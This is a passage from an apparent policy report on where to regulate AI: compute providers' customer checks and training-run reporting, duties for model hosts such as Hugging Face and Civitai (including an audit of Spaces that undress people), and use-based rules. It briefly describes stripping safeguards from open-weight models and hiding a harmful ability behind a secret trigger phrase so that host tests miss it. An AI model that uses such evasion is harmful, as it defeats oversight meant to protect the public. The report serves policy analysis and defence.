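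Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial cloud would classify jobs as accurately as researchers have in studies, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types of machine. A 5 percent error rate would also be too high if each error might send the government a report about an innocent customer. A provider that classified 10,000 jobs a month and wrongly flagged one in twenty would have 500 false alarms a month. Heim and colleagues would therefore classify only the jobs of customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model. The provider would ask those customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate if the declaration and the readings don't match.

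None of these readings can show which dataset a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually help. Some chips contain a sealed area where code runs unseen by the provider, and the chip can certify facts about what ran there. A developer could then prove that it had run a safety test without revealing the model. In 2024 nobody had fully proven the technique in commercial use. The sealed area also hinders oversight, because the provider sees only what the customer chooses to certify.

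### Two jobs of very different sizes

If the law set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a cloud provider could hardly overlook a customer training a model at that threshold. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million at $2.50 an hour. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which is nearly twice as many chip-hours and implies about half as much useful work from each chip.

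Removing the safeguards from a finished open-weight model takes far less. The two House committees that examined Zhipu's model put the cost at a few thousand dollars, so the second column of the table assumes $5,000.

| | Training a model at the threshold | Removing a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 2,000 |
| Chips and time | About 29,000 for 100 days | 8 for about ten days |
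| Rental cost | $174 million | $5,000 |
| Share of the threshold | 100 percent | 0.003 percent |

Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which the large run would reach on days 50 and 80. In practice the provider would know earlier, because a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to reserve them and usually negotiates with sales staff. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would leave few doubtful cases. The person removing safeguards would use far too little compute to trigger a warning.

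Lowering the threshold to 2,000 chip-hours would catch the small job along with many harmless ones. A provider that owns 100,000 chips and rents them out all year sells 876 million chip-hours. That is enough for about a dozen runs at the 10^26 threshold, or for 438,000 jobs of 2,000 chip-hours. The small jobs might include a university's experiments and an insurer's model for reading contracts. The provider can't use billing records and power readings to tell these from the removal of safeguards, because the difference is in the training examples. Eight chips also fit in a single server, which a modifier could buy instead of renting.

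Egan and Heim accept this limit and acknowledge that some models that need little computation already raise concerns about biochemical weapons or cyberattacks. They think a threshold low enough to include every such model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry, so they leave those models to other safeguards. A compute provider's chance to intervene therefore comes during the original model's training run, before anyone can download the weights.

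### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed a know-your-customer rule in January 2024. The rule included duties to identify every foreign customer and to report large training runs. The bureau's notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), cites an order on malicious cyber activity that President Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal also carried out part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

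*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would apply to any American firm offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It covers free trials, cheap virtual servers and whole rented machines, with no minimum size. A company that only lets customers query a ready-made model would apparently fall outside it, because those customers can't install their own software.

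Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If they are all US persons, the provider would have no further duties for that account. So the rule would not cover an American who rents chips to remove a model's safeguards, however large the job, but it would cover an American start-up with a founder who owns 30 percent of the shares, lives in Paris, and isn't a US citizen or permanent resident.

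The provider would collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would verify their identity through documents or other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or goes unused. Its written procedures would have to specify when it will refuse, restrict or close an account because it can't establish who the customer is.

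The proposal also covers foreign resellers, because customers could otherwise avoid the rules by renting through them. The American provider must ensure that each reseller runs an identification programme, and must give the department the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knows that a reseller has failed to correct a problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. A provider or reseller with an approved programme for deterring abuse could get an exemption from the identification rules, but not from the duty to report training runs.

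A provider would have to report once it has "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that results or could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal gives no number for "large" and leaves the technical conditions to later guidance. (Biden's order used 10^26 operations.) It takes its definition of knowledge from the export regulations, which include awareness of a high probability and let officials infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider wouldn't have to read a customer's files, but if it rented 29,000 linked chips to a foreign AI laboratory for 100 days, it would struggle to deny knowing what they were for.

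Under the proposal, a cloud company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. A deal for a model too small to be covered can become reportable if the plans change.

Industry objected that providers would have to judge the nature of their customers' models. The i2Coalition, which represents firms that build and run internet infrastructure, argues in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This would give small providers a clear way to comply, but a dishonest customer could evade the rule by certifying falsely. Heim and colleagues' approach of checking a customer's declaration against usage data seems a better compromise, because the provider can test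 the customer's account of the job without opening any files.

A provider would have 15 days to report. A reseller would have the same time to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would identify the customer, the estimated amount of computation, the expected start and end dates, and the chips in use. It would also describe how the customer protects its weights and list relevant security breaches in the past four years. In most cases officials would receive it with much of a 100-day run still to go. They could ask further questions, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because somebody might misuse the model later. The proposal lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict foreign persons with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious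 cyber activity, but a new laboratory would have no such pattern.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a run costing $174 million, the maximum would be $348 million, which is large enough for any cloud company to take seriously. Wilful violations can also lead to prison.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become binding. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports, but Trump himself had issued the 2021 order on customer identification. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, which suggests that no mandatory system was running.

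### Cluster duties and controls on remote access

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a different version, SB 1047, which would have done more than most proposals to make the provider an enforcer. It would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones, but only when they used enough computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator of a computing cluster would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing, keep records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any models the customer was training or running.

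The bill defined a cluster as machines on a fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, the figure in Biden's order. This minimum was so high that a developer could have trained a model at the threshold on a cluster too small to fall under the bill. In the example above, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If that is 40 percent of its capacity, its rated speed is about 10^15, and the 29,000 chips together have a capacity of 2.9 × 10^19, less than a third of the bill's minimum. Manufacturers give chips higher ratings for less precise arithmetic, so an operator and a regulator might well have disagreed about a cluster's capacity. Heim and colleagues noted that the federal version of the minimum would also miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

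Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The $5,000 job supports his objection for small modifications, but not for the large training run that has to precede them. SB 53, California's developer law enacted a year later, places no duties on cluster operators.

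Federal concern has shifted from what customers train to which country they come from. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a cloud provider. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips much as it controls shipments. It had evidently not become law by late June, when lawmakers were still describing cloud rental as an open loophole.

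That complaint accompanied the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give them the "legal clarity" to do so. This would help a provider that suspects misuse but worries about the legal risk of disclosing a customer's affairs, though it would do little to persuade a provider that would rather keep a customer worth $174 million. American banks mostly ignored a mandatory reporting duty until a regulator fined one of them, so a voluntary system seems unlikely to produce many reports about valuable customers.

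The Commerce Department has since issued an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

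This comes close to a know-your-customer rule, because an operator who wants to comply with the licensing rules has to know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing it buys. Billing records show how much a customer buys, but ownership is harder to establish because a customer can hide behind shell companies. The rules also give the United States some leverage over foreign developers such as Zhipu, because it can try to deny them the chips for their next models. But the rules place no new limits on a reckless developer in Texas or France.

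Egan and Heim had recommended a narrower restriction, covering only very large amounts of computing and only companies on the US trade blacklist. They warned that a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds would reduce American providers' market share, push China to build its own capacity and end whatever insight the providers have into how Chinese customers use the chips. How much the new rule risks these effects depends on what counts as "significant" and how readily the department grants licences.

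### Privacy and cost

The 2024 proposal would have required a student in Nairobi who rents a small virtual server to give an American company a home address, phone number and payment details. Critics, including a US presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, argued that identifying every foreign customer would harm privacy and American competitiveness and do little to stop cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues don't defend that part of the proposal. Their scheme covers only customers who use enough computing to build or run a frontier system. These are mostly large companies, whose data European privacy law protects less strictly than data about individuals. A customer spending $174 million also can't expect to be anonymous, even without regulation.

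How the government might use the information is a harder problem. A report that a foreign company has begun a large training run reveals a valuable commercial secret to a state that may favour the company's rivals. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They suggest that American providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some information with Washington. Providers could also report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Both ideas would reassure customers, but the US government would know less about who is training what.

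The costs depend just as much on the threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. A size threshold would spare most cloud companies similar costs. A provider with 5,000 of the chips in the example would need about 580 days to complete a 10^26 run, so the law could exempt it from most duties without missing many frontier models. The 2024 proposal had no such exemption. Providers could fit their programmes to their size, but even a small web host would have needed written procedures, annual certifications and supervision of its foreign resellers. Many small firms would probably have found it cheaper to turn foreign customers away.

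### Private data centres, foreign clouds and divided training

Some of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues say that the law should treat a company's internal use of chips like a sale to a customer, so that it can't avoid the rules by supplying its own computing. They admit that such a company has a strong incentive to give false reports, and that a cloud company with a large stake in a developer has a similar one. They propose direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on partnerships between cloud companies and developers.

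This weakens verification for the best-known companies, but a developer list captures those companies most easily. Provider duties add more for a laboratory that has raised $200 million, rents all its computing power and has had no press coverage. Under Biden's order, American developers reported their own training runs, and nobody was responsible for checking whether all of them did. Heim and colleagues would have providers identify large domestic customers too, which would probably require a new statute because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to dealings with foreign persons.

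A developer turned away by an American cloud could go to a foreign one. Egan and Heim thought that even a purely American scheme would have global significance, because US companies owned most of the world's large data centres, but they expected it to eventually drive customers to countries with lighter rules. Their paper and the one by Heim and colleagues both propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates money-laundering rules. Heim and colleagues add that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their data centres. This would work only while the allies kept their lead in making chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could significantly harm the American semiconductor industry. Governments sceptical of AI risk might also advertise light supervision, much as Ireland attracted multinational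 companies with low taxes.

Developers could also divide a run among several sites. A provider that owns all the sites can see the whole run, but if the sites belong to different providers, each might see only an amount of compute below the threshold. Bank customers did much the same by splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to split its training among more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few providers have that much capacity. The argument is persuasive for a model of 10^27 operations but much less so for one that only just exceeds 10^26. A developer could split the smaller training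 run among three providers and use about a third of the threshold at each, which wouldn't set off even the 50 percent warning.

Providers could respond by tracking how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. If the developer moved from one provider to the next, it would still rent 29,000 chips from each for about 33 days, an order large enough to stand out on its own. If it used all three at once, each would supply fewer than 10,000 chips, but the developer would have to coordinate training between distant data centres. That slows the work and raises the cost, although better methods could reduce both effects.

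Providers would have to compare records to catch the second arrangement. Because they are competitors, antitrust law may restrict what they can tell one another about their customers. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and Egan and Heim ask for similar guidance on large purchases of computing. They also suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would identify a developer that used the same name everywhere, but the providers would have to discover who owned three shell companies before they could match them.

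## The case for regulating model hosting platforms

A compute provider will probably not notice someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model on $5,000 of rented chips. But to share the result widely, that person has to upload it where others can find it. For most kinds of model that is Hugging Face, and for image and video models it is often Civitai. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). A regulator could not list the people behind 3 million models, but it could regulate the site they all upload to.

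Abuse also seems to be concentrated in a few models. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at which open-weight video models people use to make sexual material. They searched for the names of ten popular model families from Hugging Face on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives models to evade Civitai's moderators. They counted explicit and ordinary results separately. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86 percent of the results on the explicit forums and 40 percent on the ordinary ones. On Civitai and the archive, Wan alone accounted for 62 percent of the explicit results and 41 percent of the ordinary ones.

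Search results are a rough measure because Kamachee and colleagues have to assume that a model popular for explicit video in general is also popular for fake explicit videos of real people who never consented. Wan's share of the explicit videos on Civitai (94 percent) is barely higher than its share of the ordinary ones (91 percent), so part of its dominance reflects its general popularity. But the concentration matters more than its cause when deciding where to place a duty. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that hosts foreseeably worsen the harm if they don't look for and remove models designed for this kind of abuse.

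### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Models are harder to moderate than photographs because a model is a file of numbers, and a moderator can tell very little from it until someone runs it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, Civitai and the software site GitHub handle this problem, using the sites' policies and their public discussions with users.

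A model can contain content that nobody put there on purpose. Language models memorise some of their training text, and researchers found that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. Models also combine what they have learned, so one might assemble a private person's biography from scattered posts, or imitate a singer's voice in a song the singer never recorded. The host usually can't inspect the training data, and even with the data it couldn't foresee every combination. The host may learn of a problem only when many people are already using the model.

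It is often unclear when a model legally counts as the content it can produce. British law on child abuse images covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would qualify. The law on intimate images of adults in England and Wales covers pictures that appear to show the victim, which could include artificial ones. Gorwa and Veale leave open whether a model could count as such a picture, and whether it would need to come with a ready-made prompt or whether the latent ability to produce the picture would be enough.

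A model is also a tool, and the host has to choose a standard for judging it. If the host judges a program that swaps faces in videos by its intended use, it leaves the program up because the uploader describes it as a film-editing tool. If the host judges by actual misuse, it needs evidence of what people did with the program on their own computers. If it judges by possible misuse, it has to remove almost every capable image model. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the simplest to check, but an uploader can easily lie about it.

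### How hosts moderate now

Hosts have mostly written their rules after a scandal. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hatred. He let the bot post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff discussed the case publicly on the model's page. They blocked the model after finding no licence or access check that would restrict it to research.

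Gorwa and Veale identify four practices that hosts have developed: open policy-making, access limits, licences and automated moderation. Kilcher could defend the project in an open discussion, and GitHub has similarly consulted its users on draft rules. But Hugging Face had about 300,000 models in August 2023 and has ten times as many now, so its staff can't debate every controversial one.

Access limits make a model harder to get without removing it. In 2018 GitHub began requiring users to log in before downloading a popular face-swapping program, a restriction it seems to have dropped the next year. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to give contact details and accept a licence before downloading a model, but it didn't verify those details when Gorwa and Veale studied it. They suggest that this may be closer to "friction theatre" than to prevention. Hugging Face applied a stricter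 limit to Meta's Llama 2, releasing the files only to people on a list that Meta supplied.

Licences set conditions on what people do with a model after downloading it. Hugging Face has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which forbid uses such as predicting who will commit crimes or making realistic images of people without disclosing that they are artificial. The share of its models under these licences rose from 0.5 percent in September 2022 to almost 10 percent four months later. Breaches mostly happen on the user's own machine, where the host can't see them, and developers don't have to enforce the terms. If the host enforces them instead, it has to interpret hundreds of different sets of terms chosen by developers. Gorwa and Veale regard this as a more expensive and less consistent form of ordinary moderation.

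Automated moderation works best on images, because software can examine them directly. In 2023 Civitai sent every uploaded image through Amazon's image recognition service. A human also reviewed new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor, but uploaders did the marking, and those making abusive models are unlikely to mark them. Users complained that the filters removed legitimate work and left up models depicting children. At the time, Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees and an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month.

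Enforcement has been weak even where the rule was clear. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images from photographs of women, in 2019, but several copies were on the site in autumn 2023. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that Hugging Face left some models of real people online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

### What hosts already owe

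The European Union's Digital Services Act covers companies that store material for their users, including model hosts. Gorwa and Veale explain that a host isn't liable for illegal material unless it knows about it and fails to act swiftly. The knowledge has to be specific, and a notice provides it if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual investigation. A complaint about a model named after an actress, with fake nude samples on its page, would probably meet that test, but a complaint that a general image editor could undress people probably wouldn't, because the host would have to investigate what the editor does and how people use it.

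The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store. A law requiring hosts to test every upload would have to avoid conflicting with this rule, perhaps by covering only certain kinds of model.

The strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Huang, so it is probably still below the threshold, though the Act also counts visitors without accounts. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, as a very large search engine, in this tier alongside Reddit and Roblox, as Lellouche reported in *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (2026). The tier is based on audience size, which makes sense for social media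 but is a poor guide to a model host's importance, since one developer who downloads a model can build an app for a million people.

Gorwa and Veale found that a draft of the EU's AI Act treated model hosts as neither developers nor users of AI, and that classing them as distributors would conflict with their protection from liability for what users upload. But regulators have a more general power under EU product law to order takedowns and make intermediaries cooperate.

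In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects hosts from liability for most of what users upload, even after a complaint. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property, so hosts still have to deal with child abuse images and copyright claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown in it complains, but it doesn't require them to remove models that can make such images.

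Section 230 protects a host from liability only for information that somebody else provides, such as a fake nude that a user uploads. If the host's own servers run a model that produces the picture on request, a victim could argue that the host helped to create it. A court might reject this argument because the user wrote the prompt and a third party wrote the software, but the host's position is weaker than when it only stores files.

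### Six duties a law could add

| Duty | What the host does | How an uploader could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify uploaders | Checks an identity document or payment record before an account can publish | Use someone else's identity |
| Record lineage | Makes the uploader name the original model, then compares the two sets of weights | Change the weights enough to hide the connection |
| Test before listing | Runs the model on a set of requests and examines the results | Make the harmful ability appear only after a secret phrase |
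| Gate downloads | Releases the files only to approved accounts | Get approval, then post the files elsewhere |
| Match known files | Computes a digital fingerprint of each file and checks it against a list of banned ones | Alter the file slightly |
| Act on notices | Reviews a complaint by a deadline and gives the uploader reasons for any removal | Upload the model again under a new name |

Identity checks deter people who fear prosecution, and they help a victim or the police find the uploader afterwards. They also expose every hobbyist and dissident who prefers a pseudonym. A law could limit this exposure by requiring checks only for some models, such as those that generate realistic images of people, or only once a model passes a set number of downloads.

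Lineage records, which show the model each upload was built from, are useful because so many uploads descend from a few originals. If a regulator found a serious danger in one original model, the host could use the records to find its descendants. A host that has both files can often check an uploader's claim about a model's parent, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its parent. Checking is easier for an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what a particular model does and is useless without it. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024.

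Matching files by fingerprint takes little computing power, but the usual kind of fingerprint changes completely when a single number in the file changes, so it catches only exact copies. Exact copies are still common. When users moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, a list of fingerprints shared between the two sites could have flagged every unaltered file.

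Testing by hosts has an advantage over any duty on developers, because the host can examine a modified version that the original developer may never have seen. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the developers of the ten video models they studied reported testing how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes. The computing cost looks manageable. If each test took five minutes on one chip at $2.50 an hour, testing 3 million models would use 250,000 chip-hours and cost about $625,000. Large language models need several chips and much longer tests, but a host could begin with image and video models.

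Judging test results takes more work than producing them. A reviewer or classifier can quickly detect whether an image editor has undressed someone. But only an expert can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model can't produce a correct one. A host also can't test for child abuse images by generating them, because making such images is a crime in many countries. Pre-listing tests therefore suit some dangers much better than others, and the catastrophic risks behind the frontier laws are among the hardest to test for.

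Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts start with less ambitious measures, such as scanning titles and descriptions for suspicious words, building classifiers that flag models for review, and hiring people to search for harmful ones. In January 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for five words that abusers often use as code, and found more than 26,000 models. The words include "realistic" and "girl", so many of those models may be harmless, and people would have to review them. At ten minutes per model, reviewing them all would take about 4,300 hours, or two to three years of one person's work. Hugging Face could easily staff this, but a company with ten employees would struggle.

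A host could also set conditions for the few original models on which most abuse depends, for instance by asking developers to remove explicit images from the training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 after releasing earlier versions without effective filtering. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 explicit models on Civitai derived from the 1.x versions and 186 derived from 2.x. Those counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because few people used the 2.x versions for anything. Explicit models made up about a third of all 1.x derivatives and a sixth of all 2.x derivatives, which is still a worthwhile reduction.

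### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face stores models and also offers Spaces, small web applications that let anyone use a model in a browser without installing anything. After someone uploads an application, Hugging Face runs it on its own machines or rents the uploader better ones by the hour. For these applications the company is an inference provider as well as a host, so the prompts and pictures people submit pass through its servers.

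AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, audited these applications in the summer of 2026 and reported the results in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The auditors first reviewed source code. On 25 June they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks, and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces reviewed, 3 percent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The language model may have misread some code, and a code review can miss safeguards in the underlying model.

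Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and gave each a plain six-word prompt to undress the person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone and did not try to get around refusals. Seven models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

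To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise these Spaces as sexual. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Bouchaud and Semenzin sorted the requests with an AI model and checked a sample by hand.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
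|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73 percent of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83 percent of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7 percent of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests that involved a recognisable public figure | 3.6 percent of all requests | 39 |

Women made up 95 percent of the people whom users sought to undress or sexualise. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, since openly sexual Spaces would attract more such requests. That seems too confident, because people refused by ChatGPT may try one unfamiliar Space after another, and someone who gets an error message may reword the request and be counted twice. The researchers recorded no account details, so they can't say how many people sent the requests, and they don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, 53 requests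 for sexual images of minors in one week, on a few unknown Spaces, is a serious finding.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or is made without the consent of the people shown. According to a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, which cites WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company also reportedly said that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

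Hugging Face's claim about live filtering may have some merit. Each Space is a separate program, and its author decides how it receives requests and returns results, so a single filter might not work for all of them. But a host can also find out what a Space does by sending it a test picture and checking the result. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this automatically and had already found Spaces that could undress people in pictures. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project's web page, presents this as proof that automatic detection is feasible. The prototype doesn't refute Hugging Face's claim, but it makes the claim much less important. Testing also protects users' privacy, because the host looks only at its own test pictures and not at users' traffic.

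Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's ranking member, sent the letter to Delangue on 30 July. She asked what review a Space had to pass before it went public, how many Spaces the company had removed, and which technical obstacles prevented filtering. She also asked how Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service share the work of preventing misuse. No statute divides that work among them, and each can plausibly say that another is responsible. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

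Spaces also supply the kind of tool targeted by the EU's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply on 2 December.

### Open science and free expression

Huang argues for open models, but he has a commercial interest in them because Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. Universities, start-ups and public institutions can use these models to build on advanced systems without training their own. In August 2023, one of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face was a speech recogniser that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted from a Facebook model. A law that required a safety review before every upload would delay this student's model as much as it would delay an undressing tool. A narrower law could avoid this by requiring tests only for models that produce realistic images or video of people. It is harder to avoid burdening researchers who study dangerous models. GPT-4chan,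 for example, could have helped someone build a hate speech detector.

The free-expression objection has more evidence, because hosts have often removed legitimate work. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice that the complaint was mistaken, then created a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but many security researchers objected to the removal because researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available.

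In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that appears to have let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Its staff cited a ban on political activities in the licence of the underlying voice software. The model was plausibly satire, which human rights law protects. Hugging Face partly redacted the removal request it published, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from a government, a rights holder or an ordinary user. GitHub had handled similar models differently in 2021, when a Chinese industry body asked it to remove them under Chinese law. Many stayed accessible from Europe.

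These cases are a good argument against vague duties and heavy penalties, since a host that is liable for leaving a model up but not for wrongly removing it will remove too much. They are a weaker argument against regulation itself. Hugging Face removed the Xi model under its own rules, without any legal duty to host or delete it. A law could require hosts to publish removal requests in full, give uploaders reasons and let them appeal. It could also stop hosts from enforcing licence terms that ban political speech.

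Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face adds to the concern. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether it would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Once the deal closes, a hosting law would give a chipmaker official reasons to delay or remove models built for its rivals' hardware. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has promised that the site will stay open to all models and chips, but a right to appeal such decisions to someone outside the company would be a better safeguard.

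In response to the objection that removals are pointless when copies already exist, Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles still deter casual users. They cite research in which legal sales rose by 11 to 14 percent after search engines removed links to pirated material. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike people who pirate films, abusers have no legal substitute. But many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up if they can no longer find the tool with a single search.

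GitHub's experience with the email attack code suggests a way to limit the damage to research. GitHub first proposed removing any malicious software that supported active attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower policy aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver the software, so researchers could still download the code. A hosting law could likewise require Hugging Face to test the image editors it runs for the public, and to remove stored files only when they are designed for abuse or plainly illegal. General-purpose weights would stay available to researchers and to anyone else with a computer powerful enough to run them.

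## The case for regulating the organisations that use AI

A model host can test whether an image editor undresses people, but it can't see that a bank is using a downloaded language model to reject loan applications, which the bank itself knows. Supporters of use-based regulation believe that most harm from AI arises when an organisation decides what to use a model for. They would therefore put the duties on the bank, hospital, employer or app maker that chose the use, regardless of who trained the model. One company might use a model to write recipes while another uses it to rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone out of a career.

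Regulating the organisations that use AI doesn't require a list of developers. A bank that replaces an American model with a Chinese one, or with a derivative that a hobbyist posted last week, keeps the same duties and the same supervisor. Governor Newsom drew on this reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting among other things that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation that authorises an AI agent's action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. Wang finds similar thinking in official frameworks from NIST, Singapore and Japan, which mainly address the organisations that use AI.

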